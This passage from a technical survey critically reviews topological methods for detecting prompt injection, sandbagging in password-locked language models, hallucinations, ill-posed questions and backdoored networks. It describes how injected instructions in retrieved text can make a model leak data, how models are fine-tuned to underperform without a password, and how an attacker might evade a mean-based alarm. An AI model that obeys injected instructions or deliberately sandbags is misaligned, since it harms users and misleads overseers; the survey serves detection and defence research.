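A small p-value means that a difference between two groups is hard to explain by chance. The difference may be tiny, and unfamiliar images need not score higher. Suppose normal images score 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, while unfamiliar images score only 2 and 3, also equally often. In large groups, the test by Yeh and Yang will almost certainly detect the difference, because no unfamiliar image scores 1 or 4. Yet the AUC for single images is exactly 50%, counting ties as half. An image that scores 2 or 3 could come from either group, and the most extreme scores all belong to normal images.

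An alarm from a batch test is evidence that something about the batch has changed. All the images may be slightly unusual, a few may be very unusual, or the batch may contain familiar subjects in unfamiliar proportions. The test doesn't identify which images caused the alarm, and a batch that raises no alarm may still contain anomalous images.

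## Experiments on batches of language model prompts

Datta and colleagues found that a network places unfamiliar images farther apart than familiar ones, which raises the mean H0 lifetime of a batch. Fay and colleagues looked for a similar change in language models, both when a prompt contains hidden instructions and when a model has been trained to conceal its abilities. They studied six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, and their classifier distinguished normal from abnormal batches without error. They presented a revised version of the work in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

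### Hidden instructions and locked models

The main experiment concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model will read on a user's behalf. A model that follows them may leak the user's private data. The prompts come from the test set of *TaskTracker*, which has more than 62,000 examples. Each combines a user's request with retrieved text. In the attacked examples, this text also contains an instruction to do something the user didn't ask for, such as writing code.

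The six models are Phi-3 mini, Phi-3 medium, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, LLaMA 3 8B and LLaMA 3 70B. For each layer they examined, Fay and colleagues used 64 barcodes from clean batches and 64 from attacked batches, with 4,096 prompts in each batch. After removing correlated statistics, they trained a logistic regression on 70% of these barcodes. It classified all the remaining barcodes correctly in every model. The published results cover layers 1, 8, 16, 24 and 32, so they leave out the last 48 of LLaMA 3 70B's 80 layers.

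The second experiment tested sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. Fay and colleagues had GPT-4 write 3,347 questions in the style of a benchmark on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and removed any that the original models couldn't answer. They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B and LLaMA 3 8B on two versions of each question, so that the models answered correctly when the prompt contained a password and incorrectly when it didn't (the "locked" state). The barcode classifier again separated the locked and unlocked states perfectly.

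### Topological compression

Under attack, H0 deaths typically occur later, and there are fewer loops, which appear later and last longer. Fay and colleagues call this change "topological compression". "Compression" refers to the attacked cloud's simpler structure, even though the cloud is more spread out than the clean one.

Removing correlated statistics left only four for layer 24 of Mistral 7B: the mean H0 death, the number of loops, the shortest loop lifetime and the number of H0 bars. The number of H0 bars is the same for every cloud of 4,096 distinct points, so at most three of the four were informative, and the classifier still made no errors.

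Larger activations could explain part of the change, but Fay and colleagues provide some evidence that they don't explain all of it. They measured how each prompt changed the activations relative to a baseline, then took the average cosine distance between those changes. Cosine distance ignores the length of vectors. In deeper layers, attacked prompts were usually more spread out by this measure too, although they were less spread out in the middle layers of LLaMA 3 70B. But the average cosine distance can be computed without a barcode, so this evidence also suggests that a simpler statistic could detect much of the same spread.

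The attacked prompts may also be more varied. The injected tasks come from several sources, including coding exercises and jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). These extra tasks could make an attacked batch cover more subjects than a clean one, which would spread its points farther apart even if none of the tasks were malicious. Adding equally varied but harmless text to the clean prompts would test this explanation.

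The effect also seems to depend on how the model responds to an injected instruction. Fay and colleagues grouped the attacked prompts by whether the model carried out, refused or ignored the instruction. For each prompt, they took the 30 nearest neighbours and measured how evenly these varied in different directions. In the middle layers of a LLaMA 3 model, the variation was more even than for clean prompts when the model carried out or ignored the instruction, but less even when it refused. They chose 30 neighbours because that number gave the largest difference between clean and attacked prompts, so the measured effect is probably somewhat exaggerated.

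### Where the signature fades or reverses

The table shows how much later loops appear, on average, in the attacked or locked condition than in the clean or unlocked one. A negative number means they appear earlier, contrary to the signature. Distances tend to grow with depth, so the sign is easier to compare across layers than the magnitude.

| Layer | LLaMA 3 8B, injection | Mistral 7B, injection | Phi-3 mini, injection | LLaMA 3 8B, locked | Mistral 7B, locked |
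|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | −0.0004 | −0.0011 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 1.78 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| 24 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 6.20 | 0.12 | −0.67 |
| 32 | 18.3 | 14.7 | 1.0 | 0.98 | −14.6 |

For injected instructions, the signature is almost absent in layer 1 but consistent from layer 8 onwards. The number of loops is less reliable. Its difference reverses by a large margin in the last layer of Phi-3 mini, where attacked clouds have 136 more loops.

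The locked Mistral model is the clearest exception. From layer 16 onwards, its loops appear earlier than in the unlocked state, and in the last layer this difference is as large as the one under injection but in the opposite direction. An alarm based on late-forming loops and set up using injected prompts would therefore be less likely to go off when Mistral was hiding its abilities. The number of loops in the last layer hardly changes, falling by 9 in the locked state compared with 166 under injection. The direction of the mean H0 death's influence also changes from layer to layer.

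The classifier still made no errors on this model because it learned new weights for it. Perfect accuracy in every model shows that the two conditions differ in each one, but not necessarily in the same way. This weakens the ICLR abstract's claim that a consistent signature "persists throughout" both kinds of attack.

The password is also a confounder in the sandbagging experiment. It appears in all the unlocked prompts and none of the locked ones, so the barcodes may differ because of the extra text. Giving both sets of prompts to the original, untampered model would show how much difference the password makes by itself. Even if the locked state has its own shape, an operator who doesn't know the password has no unlocked batch to compare it with.

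### What the perfect accuracy measures

Judging 4,096 prompts at once is far easier than judging one. By the formula given earlier for batches of images, a score that ranks a random attacked prompt above a random clean one only 52% of the time would reach an AUC of 99.9% when averaged over 4,096 independent prompts. Fay and colleagues got perfect accuracy in the later layers of Mistral 7B with only 30 batches of 100 prompts per condition. With batches of 100, a score would need an AUC of about 62% on single prompts to reach the same 99.9%. Barcode statistics aren't exactly averages of single scores, but the mean H0 death is an average over thousands of tree edges, so its random variation also shrinks as the batch grows.

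The linear methods in the revised paper had a harder task than the barcode classifier because they judged each activation vector separately. One of them, linear discriminant analysis, finds the weighted sum of activations that best separates two labelled groups, taking into account how much each group varies. It scored between 0.995 and 1.000, where 1 is perfect, using one prompt at a time. The barcode classifier scored 1.000 using thousands of prompts at a time. Averaging the linear method's scores over even a small batch would probably leave it with almost no errors too.

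One would expect this if injected instructions push activations in a common direction, which a linear method can detect but a barcode can't. *TaskTracker*, introduced in *Get my drift?* (2024), relies on a similar idea. It compares a model's activations before and after the model reads the retrieved text, and trains a logistic regression on the difference to classify each prompt separately.

The barcode classifier also needs labelled attacks, since it was trained on examples of both conditions. A topological monitor would be more attractive if it needed only normal data, as Topological Uncertainty does for images.

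Detectors that don't use topology also perform better when given many inputs together. EleutherAI's *mad research update*, on attempts to detect anomalies from language model activations, reports AUCs above 99.9% on some data sets when the detector could use statistics of the whole test set, and above 95% when it could not.

Fay and colleagues reply that they aim to describe how attacks change a model's representations and to compare this change across models, not to build the best detector. *Holes in Latent Space*, an earlier version of their paper, called a direct comparison with other techniques "neither feasible nor meaningful" because the techniques measure different aspects of a model. The ability to compare models is a strength of their approach. The weights of a linear classifier trained on Mistral can't be meaningfully applied to LLaMA, whose neurons have different roles, but mean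 H0 death can be computed for both. However, a perfect classification score adds little to this comparison, which depends mainly on whether the statistics move in the same direction in different models.

### Do training and test batches share prompts?

The batches overlap heavily, because together they hold far more prompts than the data set does. If half of the data set is clean, each clean prompt appears in eight or nine of the 64 clean batches on average. About 45 of these batches go into training, so roughly 99.8% of the prompts in a test batch would also appear in at least one training batch. Fay and colleagues describe splitting the barcodes into training and test sets, but they don't describe splitting the prompts first.

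The overlap makes the test easier, though not by letting the classifier memorise prompts, since it receives only a few summary numbers per batch. Batches that reuse the same prompts vary less than batches of new prompts would, and any accidental difference between the clean and attacked collections, such as a different mix of subjects, reappears in every batch. The perfect score therefore shows that two fixed collections of prompts have different barcodes, but not how often a batch of new, harmless prompts would raise a false alarm.

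The results for smaller batches are less open to this objection. With 30 batches of 100 prompts per condition, only about 7% of the prompts in a test batch would also appear in a training batch, yet accuracy in the later layers was still perfect. Shared prompts can't explain that result, but a difference between the two collections could. The best check would be to divide the prompts into separate training and test pools, preferably from different sources, before drawing any batches. Other researchers could do this because Microsoft's *TaskTracker* page offers the activations on request.

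The sandbagging data contain only 3,347 questions, and the activations come from a held-out part of them, so a batch of 4,096 prompts in one state can't contain only different questions. Fay and colleagues don't explain how they formed these batches. If they repeated questions, the copies would lie at distance zero from one another and lower the mean H0 death.

### Following neurons from layer to layer

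The neuron clouds, which plot each neuron's activations in two layers, avoid the batch problem because each cloud represents a single prompt. Fay and colleagues computed these clouds for 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked prompts in each of three models, and tracked the total lifetime of the loops across the network.

In Mistral 7B, clean prompts had a larger total than attacked ones in the early layers, but attacked prompts had the larger total from about layer 12. LLaMA 3 8B showed a similar crossover at around layer 15 or later. In Phi-3 mini, clean prompts had the larger total throughout. A threshold chosen on one model may therefore flag clean prompts instead of attacked ones on another, as with the batches.

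Rescaling the activations reduced the difference between clean and attacked prompts but didn't remove it. When Fay and colleagues also shuffled the neuron indices, the difference shrank much further. This control, one of the strongest parts of the study, shows that some of the signal depends on how individual neurons change between neighbouring layers, and that neither the overall size of the activations nor the spread of their values fully explains it.

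The crossover disappeared after rescaling, so it probably came from scale. *Holes in Latent Space* instead takes its disappearance as confirmation that the differences reflect shape and not size. The smaller difference that remains after rescaling is better evidence for a change of shape.

Fay and colleagues also looked for a way to choose the most useful layers without knowing which prompts are attacks. They pooled all the prompts and computed the variance of the total loop lifetime at each point in the network. In all three models, four of the five points with the highest variance were also among the five where clean and attacked prompts differed most.

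However, half of the pooled prompts were attacks, so the difference between the groups was itself part of the variance. If a share p of the prompts are attacks and the two groups' averages differ by D, then

pooled variance = average variance within the groups + p(1 − p) · D²

With groups of equal size, the last term is D²/4. If only 1% of prompts are attacks, the term is about 25 times smaller, and ordinary variation among clean prompts would largely determine which layers stood out. The method would need a test with rare attacks before an operator could rely on it.

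These experiments compare averages over many prompts, so they don't establish how well a neuron cloud can identify a single attacked prompt, although it could be used for that.

### Attacks written to evade another detector

Fay and colleagues also examined attacks from a public competition. Participants had designed some of these to get past the *TaskTracker* detector and other defences. The competition data had no matching harmless examples, so the researchers had a language model write 100 and checked them by hand. They then compared one barcode for each group, using layer 16 of Mistral 7B.

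The attacked cloud had 4 loops, which appeared later than the clean cloud's 12. The median H0 death rose from 56.1 to 58.9. These differences fit the signature, but the mean H0 death, the leading statistic in the main experiment, fell from 55.4 to 51.7. Fay and colleagues attribute the fall to a few attacked prompts that lie very close together and consider the median more reliable. Competition entries that are near copies of one another would have this effect. An attacker could presumably also cause it by sending many similar prompts, which an alarm based on a high mean would then miss.

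The clouds also seem to have had different sizes, since the clean barcode has 64 H0 bars and the attacked one has 50. Fewer points generally lie farther apart and form fewer loops. If the data vary in about five dimensions, reducing 64 points to 50 increases the typical spacing by 5%, which is also how much the median rose. The drop from 12 loops to 4 is harder to explain by size alone, but one barcode per group doesn't show how much such counts vary by chance. Differences between the competitors' writing and a language model's could also contribute.

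Even without these problems, the test wouldn't show resistance to an adaptive attack, because the competitors were trying to evade other defences and none of them was trying to keep the barcode normal.

### Criticism and related findings

Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2026), in *Topological Attribution Distance (TAD)*, criticise the approach for using only the last token and for needing batches that are entirely clean or entirely attacked. They conclude that it can't judge a single response and isn't suitable for real-time use. Their own method traces a response to the documents that influenced it. It builds a cloud from the response and measures how the cloud's barcode changes when they remove one document. Their criticism applies to the batch experiments, but it overlooks the neuron clouds, which describe single prompts. Those clouds haven't been properly tested as a detector.

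The need for uniform batches is a serious limitation, as it was for images. A score with an AUC of 62% on single prompts separated uniform batches of 100 almost perfectly. But if only 1% of the prompts in an abnormal batch are attacks, the score's AUC is about 58%, even for batches of 4,096.

The closest thing to a replication so far is *The Shape of Vulnerability*, by Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues (2026). They compared clean texts with texts that began with an adversarial prefix, meant either to make a model underperform or to inject a malicious instruction. They used six small models, including BERT and DistilGPT2, and 20 to 50 texts per condition. They analysed the attention between the tokens of each text rather than a cloud of prompts.

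Tsai and colleagues also call the change they found topological compression, but it differs from what Fay and colleagues found. Loops in the attacked texts were shorter-lived, and with the prefixes meant to cause underperformance, the number of loops also peaked earlier and at a higher level than in clean texts. Fay and colleagues had found fewer loops, which appeared later and lasted longer. The two results neither contradict nor confirm each other, because a loop among the tokens of one text has little to do with a loop among thousands of prompts.

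The prefixes also made the attacked texts longer, and length alone can change an attention graph. Most of the models are encoders such as BERT, which represent text but don't carry out instructions, so a prefix telling them to underperform can't have its intended effect. The barcodes may reflect only the extra words. Testing a harmless prefix of the same length would help to check this.

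## Detectors built on attention graphs and reasoning traces

A batch test can't identify the prompt that caused an alarm. Detectors in several newer studies evaluate one answer, question or written solution at a time, which is closer to what the operator of a language model needs. Some detect hallucinations, while others detect poor reasoning or badly posed questions, and a detector that finds one of these problems may miss the others.

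*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) uses "hallucination" for fluent text that is false or lacks support. It distinguishes factual hallucinations, which conflict with the real world, from unfaithful ones, which depart from the supplied text or instructions or contradict themselves. If a document gives the wrong date for a treaty, an answer that repeats the date is false but faithful to the document. An answer that gives the correct date from memory is unfaithful, even though it is true. Reasoning can go wrong even when every fact is right, as when a model calculates 5 + 5 × 5 as 50. An ambiguous question is a problem with the input rather than the model's output.

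### How TOHA scores an answer

TOHA, the detector by Bazarova and colleagues, is meant to identify unfaithful answers in retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and puts them in the model's prompt. For each attention head, it uses the measure described earlier, in which edges have length 1 minus the attention weight and all distances between prompt tokens are zero. The H0 lifetimes then add up to the length of the shortest spanning forest (a set of trees) that connects every answer token to the prompt. TOHA divides this length by the number of answer tokens, which gives a value between 0 and 1, and averages the result over a few selected heads.

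A high score means the answer is weakly tied to the prompt. Setting the distances within the prompt to zero is essential. When Bazarova and colleagues used the spanning tree of the whole graph instead, the AUC for one model fell from 90% to 75% on one set of questions and from 65% to 38% on another.

Choosing the heads requires labelled answers. For each head, the researchers subtract the average score of faithful answers from that of hallucinated ones, then rank the heads by this difference. They add heads from the top of the list, up to ten, and keep the number that gives the best AUC on the labelled answers.

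TOHA's score for a head is close to a simpler quantity, the average over answer tokens of 1 minus the token's largest attention weight to any earlier token. Joining each answer token to the earlier token with that largest weight always connects the whole answer to the prompt, so this average can't be lower than TOHA's score. The two are equal if every answer token gives at least half of its attention to a single earlier token. A detector could use this average without computing a barcode, but Bazarova and colleagues don't include it among the attention statistics they test.

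Many of the selected heads are copying heads, which help a model repeat text from earlier in the prompt. When there is nothing to copy, a copying head attends to the first token by default, and this happened more often in hallucinated answers. But the first token is part of the prompt, so strong attention to it lowers the score. An answer whose tokens attended only to the first token would score zero, like an answer firmly based on the documents. The method therefore works only if this default attention is usually weaker than attention to copied words.

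### TOHA against simpler detectors

Bazarova and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The table shows AUCs (in percent) for Llama 2 13B, the model on which they also tested a linear probe. Entropy measures how uncertain the model was about its next token. SelfCheckGPT generates more answers to the same prompt and checks whether they agree with the first.

| Task | TOHA | Linear probe, 100 labels | Entropy | SelfCheckGPT, 20 extra answers |
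|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 92 | 65 | 66 | 88 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 88 | 78 | 78 | 75 |
| Long answers (MS MARCO) | 67 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| One-sentence summaries (XSum) | 66 | 58 | 59 | 61 |
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 56 | 55 | 53 | 60 |

TOHA did well on short answers and poorly on summaries, and the other models showed the same pattern. One reason is that a long text may contain only a few hallucinated words, which hardly change the average over all its tokens. TOHA also did worse when the answer was a single word.

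The labels probably contributed to the high scores on CoQA and SQuAD. The researchers counted an answer as faithful only if it matched a reference answer exactly, and as hallucinated only if it shared little wording with the reference and GPT-4o confirmed the error. The test excluded answers between these extremes, such as correct paraphrases, which a deployed detector would also have to judge. An exact match is often a phrase taken from the passage, which should be easy to identify with a score based on copying heads.

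TOHA's advantage over other methods was smaller on newer models, and it sometimes did worse. For Llama 3.1 8B on CoQA, SelfCheckGPT with 20 extra answers had an AUC of 95%, compared with 84% for TOHA. For Qwen 2.5 7B, entropy had 85% and TOHA 79%. However, SelfCheckGPT takes about seven times as long as TOHA even with one extra answer.

The linear probe and TOHA used the same number of labels, which makes the comparison fair for an operator with only 100 labelled answers. But a probe fits thousands of weights, while TOHA only selects a few heads, so the result doesn't show how TOHA would compare with a probe trained on thousands of answers.

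In a separate experiment, the researchers trained classifiers on features from every attention head of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. On CoQA, TOHA's prompt-to-answer distances gave AUCs of 98% and 96%. The spectral norm, which measures how much an attention matrix can stretch a vector, gave 72% and 64%, and ordinary barcode statistics gave 69% and 70%. The improvement therefore comes from measuring the link between answer and prompt, not from using barcodes as such.

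The share of attention that goes to the prompt is a simpler measure of that link. With heads chosen in the same way, it had an AUC of 76% for Llama 2 7B on CoQA, against 90% for TOHA. This is the best evidence that the spanning forest contributes something, although the average of the largest weights might contribute as much.

TOHA needs few labels. Fifty labelled answers worked almost as well as larger sets, and a version that used the four strongest copying heads needed none. On CoQA, this version's AUC was almost unchanged for Llama 2 7B, at 89%, but fell from 89% to 77% for Mistral 7B.

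Heads chosen on one data set can also work on another. In tests with Mistral 7B, heads chosen on other data sets did about as well on the two summary tasks as heads chosen on those tasks. But TOHA's AUC on those tasks was already only 60% and 66%, so it could not have fallen far before reaching chance. An operator has to choose heads again for each new model, because a head's position in one model has no counterpart in another.

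### HalluZig and zigzag persistence

TOHA measures each head separately. *HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) instead follows the attention graph of a text from layer to layer. It averages the heads in each layer and connects tokens using the strongest 10% of the attention weights, which gives one graph per layer, all with the same tokens.

An ordinary filtration can't connect these graphs because it only adds edges, while two tokens joined in one layer may be separate in the next. Zigzag persistence also allows edges to disappear. It places the union of each pair of neighbouring graphs between them:

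G₁ ⊆ G₁ ∪ G₂ ⊇ G₂ ⊆ G₂ ∪ G₃ ⊇ G₃ …

Going from G₁ to the union adds the edges that are new in layer 2, and going from the union to G₂ removes the edges that are missing from layer 2. A bar now shows the layers through which a loop survives, so its length is measured in steps through the network instead of distance.

Suppose four tokens a, b, c and d form a loop in layer 1 through the edges ab, bc, cd and da. In layer 2, da disappears and ac appears, so ab, bc and ac form a loop. Both layers have one loop, so counting loops would show no change. Zigzag persistence gives two bars, one that ends when da disappears and another that begins when ac appears. If layer 2 had kept the original four edges, a single bar would run through both layers.

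Samaga and colleagues turn the loop barcode into a persistence image, an entropy value or a curve of loop counts. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then classifies the text. Samaga and colleagues suggest that true statements produce stable loops and hallucinations produce many short-lived ones. However, they discard bars shorter than five steps as noise, which removes many of the loops that should identify hallucinations. Even if the classifier works, its results don't confirm this explanation.

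Text length is another possible explanation. If a fixed share of the attention weights is kept, doubling a text's length gives its graph about four times as many edges and many more loops. A longer text also has more chances to contain an error. Samaga and colleagues don't describe a correction for length or compare HalluZig with a classifier that uses length alone.

### How well HalluZig works

The paper's main results come from the best of several runs with different random seeds. Its appendix gives the averages of five runs, which are lower and change the comparison with LapEigvals, a detector that trains a classifier on the largest eigenvalues of matrices derived from the attention graphs. The table shows AUCs, in percent, for HalluZig with persistence images.

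| Model and questions | HalluZig, best run | HalluZig, average | LapEigvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, NQ-Open | 73.0 | 68.3 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQ-Open | 71.2 | 67.3 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 73.3 | 65.9 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TruthfulQA | 64.1 | 62.1 | 53.9 |

On average, LapEigvals did better on NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, and HalluZig did better on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Samaga and colleagues don't specify whether the LapEigvals figures are averages or best runs. GPT-4o mini labeled the answers and put 711 of the 817 in one category. A test set with a fifth of these answers would contain only about 20 from the other categories, which helps explain why the results varied so much between runs.

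HalluZig had an average AUC of about 79% on FAVA, a collection of passages in which people had marked hallucinations. LLM-Check's attention score, a simple statistic of the attention matrices, had an AUC of 68% to 72%. But LLM-Check needs no training, while HalluZig was trained on 80% of the labelled passages, several times as many as TOHA needs. At a threshold with 5% false alarms, HalluZig detected only 30% to 38% of the hallucinated passages on average. On summaries from RAGTruth, another collection with human labels, it detected 18% to 26%.

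In one experiment, Samaga and colleagues trained the classifier on one model's attention graphs and tested it on another's. It still outperformed LLM-Check's attention score, by 3 percentage points when trained on Vicuna 7B and tested on Llama 3 8B, and by 7 in the other direction. HalluZig may therefore transfer between models more easily than TOHA, which depends on particular heads. But both models read passages from the same collection, so the classifier may have learned partly from properties of the texts, such as their length.

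In another experiment, zigzag persistence had an F1 score 12.8 points higher than separate barcodes for each layer, which supports following loops between layers. F1 combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of alarms that are correct. HalluZig also reached 98% of its final F1 on FAVA using only the first 70% of the layers, but this is less impressive given how high the baseline is. The published rates imply that about 60% of the test passages contained hallucinations, so flagging every passage would give an F1 of about 75%, compared with roughly 81% for HalluZig.

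### Ill-posed questions

*TIPS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) aims to detect ill-posed questions before the model answers. These questions have no valid answer or several plausible ones, as when someone asks about a nuclear test without specifying which one. They are common in ordinary use, so an alarm doesn't necessarily indicate an unfamiliar input. It also doesn't show that the model will answer badly, since the model may respond with a clarifying question.

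Jiang and colleagues treat each prompt token as a point whose coordinates come from its activations in one layer. They take seven numbers from the barcode of this point cloud. Three describe connected components (H0): the mean lifetime, the entropy, and the five longest bars' share of the total lifetime. Four describe loops: their total and maximum lifetimes relative to the width of the cloud, their entropy, and whether there are any. A logistic regression then classifies the question.

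They also prove that two of these numbers can separate clear questions from ill-posed ones. The proof assumes the two groups already differ in shape by more than the model distorts them, so only experiments can show whether real questions differ enough.

The main test used 8,288 training questions from AmbigQA, which pairs ambiguous questions with clear versions. Across eight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the topological classifier, which used the seven numbers, had an average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 78.6%. A probe that used seven selected neurons averaged 75.5%, but it beat the topological classifier on three of the models. Limiting the probe to seven neurons gives both methods the same number of inputs, but it also handicaps the probe, which could otherwise use thousands of neurons.

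The loops added nothing on this task. A classifier using only the three H0 numbers reached a macro-F1 of 78.6%, while one using the four loop numbers reached 66.7%. Since H0 lifetimes are the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree, the distances between neighbouring tokens were enough.

Those distances may partly reflect the length of the question. The clear version usually has extra words that resolve the ambiguity, and a cloud with more points tends to have shorter edges. The topological classifier also scored between 78.0% and 79.3% on every model, while the neuron probe ranged from 66.5% to 83.6%. Such similar scores across very different models would make sense if the barcode mainly reflected the text. The main comparison doesn't include a classifier that uses only the number of tokens.

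The classifier flagged 22% to 26% of the clear questions, so false alarms would be a problem in practice. In a harder test with CLAMBER, it assigned each question to one of nine categories, eight of them for different faults. Its macro-F1 was 39.4%, compared with 36.6% for the neuron probe, but it correctly labelled only 27% to 33% of the well-posed questions. For both Gemma models, asking the model to choose a category worked better.

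Jiang and colleagues also use the seven numbers to find similar training questions, then shift the model's activations towards responses that ask for clarification or decline to answer. In tests on two models, an average of 51% of responses were acceptable, compared with 27% for a method based on selected neurons. This suggests the barcode can help choose an intervention, even if it is too unreliable to serve as an alarm.

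### The shape of written reasoning

A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes while working through a problem. Two studies analyse its shape by using a separate language model to turn each step into a vector. Their methods don't use the activations of the model that did the reasoning, so they can't detect anything that model leaves out of the text, but they work for models whose internals are inaccessible.

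In *The Shape of Reasoning*, Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected reasoning traces from eight models on 180 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They compared each trace with an expert solution using the Smith–Waterman algorithm, a method from biology for finding matching stretches in two molecular sequences. The resulting score measures similarity to the expert's steps, not correctness, so it could be low for a correct but unusual solution and high for a standard solution with one arithmetic error.

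They then tried to predict this score from barcode statistics. As a simpler alternative, they grouped similar steps into the nodes of a graph and measured properties such as path length, clustering and the number of return visits. The barcode statistics explained an average of 23.6% of the variation in the score, and the graph measures explained 6.4%.

Most of that difference comes from the number of features. The topological model had 25 independent features and the graph model had six. With 180 traces, 25 features unrelated to the score would explain about 14% of the variation by chance, and six would explain about 3%. After a standard correction for this effect, the topological features explained 11.2% of the variation and the graph features explained 3.2%. The topological features still did better for seven of the eight models.

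Adding the graph measures to the topological ones raised the corrected average only slightly, to 11.8%. Tan and colleagues instead report an average relative change of −3.4%, which is negative because one model's corrected figure fell from 2.7% to about zero, a relative drop of more than 100%.

The similarity score and the barcode also come from the same step vectors, so a quirk of the embedding model could create a correlation between them. Tan and colleagues warn that changing the embedding model, or how the text is divided into steps, can create or remove loops even if the logic stays the same. They therefore advise against treating a loop as a literal detour in the reasoning.

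*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares how accurately a model answers when prompted to reason in a single chain, explore a tree of alternatives, or build a graph whose branches can merge. With GPT-4o mini on school mathematics problems, accuracy was 67% for chains, 75.5% for trees and 79% for graphs. The average number of loops also rose, from 0.08 for chains to 0.27 for trees and 0.70 for graphs.

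This doesn't show that loops improve reasoning, because the graph method explores more possibilities and writes more text. Li and colleagues also add to each step's vector a code for its position in the chain, tree or graph, so some of the difference in shape comes from how they measure it. With GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, a test covering many subjects, the chain method had the fewest loops and the highest accuracy.

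Li and colleagues found that the direction of the relationship between loops and accuracy depends on which part of the trace they analyse. More loops went with higher accuracy across everything the model explored, but with lower accuracy along the final path to the answer. Loops also predicted accuracy less well than the number of tokens or the time taken, neither of which requires topology.

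## Screening whole models for backdoors and other changes

Apart from the password-locked language models, the experiments described so far looked for problems in a model's inputs or answers. If an attacker has planted a backdoor, the anomaly is in the model itself. A backdoored model handles ordinary inputs correctly, so measuring its accuracy on them doesn't reveal the backdoor. Someone who downloads a model usually has only the model and perhaps a few clean examples, without the trigger or the training data. Researchers therefore train many models, plant backdoors in some, and look for a difference between the two groups.

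### From correlated neurons to a verdict

In *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) run a set of images through a network and treat neurons from all its layers as points in a cloud. The distance between two neurons is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between their activations, instead of the 1 − |r| described earlier. Perfectly negatively correlated neurons are therefore at distance 2 rather than 0.

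The method builds a Vietoris–Rips filtration from these distances, computes the H0 and H1 barcodes, and reduces them to 12 numbers, including the mean H0 death time and the longest loop lifetime. A small neural network learns from labelled models which values indicate a backdoor.

Finding the loops takes a lot of computation. With 1,496 neurons, the full complex contains 558 million points, edges and triangles. A language model with 32 layers of 4,096 neurons would have about 375 trillion triangles, so an analyst would have to sample its neurons.

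Zheng and colleagues get enough inputs from a few clean images by copying each image many times and changing one randomly chosen pixel in each copy.

### Shortcuts from early to late layers

Before building the detector, Zheng and colleagues compared 70 clean and 70 backdoored ResNet-18 networks trained on handwritten digits, using images with and without the trigger. The backdoored networks had a lower mean H0 death, which means their neurons were more strongly correlated. Their longest-lived loops also lasted longer.

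The proposed explanation is that a backdoor creates a shortcut from early layers to late ones. A trigger is often a small local pattern, which neurons in the early layers can recognise. The network's decision must depend on that pattern, so some neurons in late layers become strongly correlated with early ones. In one backdoored network, the longest-lived loop contained an edge joining an early layer directly to a late one.

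The evidence for this explanation is mixed. On average, the edges that merge components span more layers in backdoored networks, and so do the longest edges in their persistent loops. But only about 10 of the 70 backdoored networks had clearly long shortcuts in their top loops. The detector also has to work without the trigger, and changing a single pixel of a clean image is unlikely to recreate it. Backdoored and clean networks still differed significantly on these altered images, so the barcode reflects some effect of the backdoor, but an active shortcut may not be the cause.

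### A proof with eight neurons

Zheng and colleagues also prove that a backdoor can change the barcode. Their example uses networks with two hidden layers of four neurons each, where every neuron outputs 0 or 1. Each input has an ordinary feature, which is positive or negative, and a second feature that serves as the trigger. The clean network uses only the ordinary feature. Its eight neurons form two groups, and all neurons in a group have identical activations, so they create no loop.

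In the backdoored network, the trigger reverses the answer. The first layer has one neuron for each value of each feature, and the second has one for each of the four combinations. If the combinations are equally common, each combination neuron has a correlation of 0.58 with the two neurons that activate it, which gives a distance of 0.42. These links join all eight neurons in a loop. The combination neurons are 1.33 apart, and at that distance triangles fill the loop, so its lifetime is 0.91.

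The theorem gives a lower bound of 0.9 on the bottleneck distance between the two barcodes, but the correct value for this example is about 0.46, because an unmatched loop contributes only half its lifetime to that distance.

The barcodes differ, but the proof only weakly supports the shortcut explanation. It concerns two hand-designed networks rather than trained ones, and the loop joins neighbouring layers without skipping any. The loop also comes from combining two features, and a clean network would need the same neurons if the right answer depended on both.

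### Detection rates

For the main test, Zheng and colleagues trained four collections of 120 to 140 networks, half of them with backdoors. The trigger was always the same small shape in a random corner of the image. The researchers trained the detector on 80% of each collection, used it to classify the rest, and repeated this five times. Its AUC was 89% for LeNet-5 and 97% for ResNet-18 on handwritten digits, and 97% for ResNet-18 and 93% for DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10.

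The highest AUC from any competing method was 81%, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. That method used simple summaries of the same correlation matrix, such as its largest singular values. The barcode therefore captured information that those summaries missed, although other simple statistics, such as the average correlation between early and late layers, might have done better.

Each test set contained only 24 to 28 networks, about half of them clean. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 12 clean networks, its actual false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 22%.

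A harder test used models from TrojAI, a US government programme on backdoor detection. These networks classify artificial traffic signs, and the backdoor triggers are randomly generated polygons. In *TEN-GUARD*, Hossain and Oates (2024) later tested other detectors on what appears to be the same TrojAI round. Their own method compresses each network's final-layer activations, breaks the results for all networks into shared patterns, and flags a network that correlates significantly with a known backdoored one. The table shows AUCs in percent, using the first of their two test sets.

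| Detector | ResNet-50, Zheng and colleagues | DenseNet-121, Zheng and colleagues | ResNet-50, Hossain and Oates | DenseNet-121, Hossain and Oates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topological | 87 | 69 | not tested | not tested |
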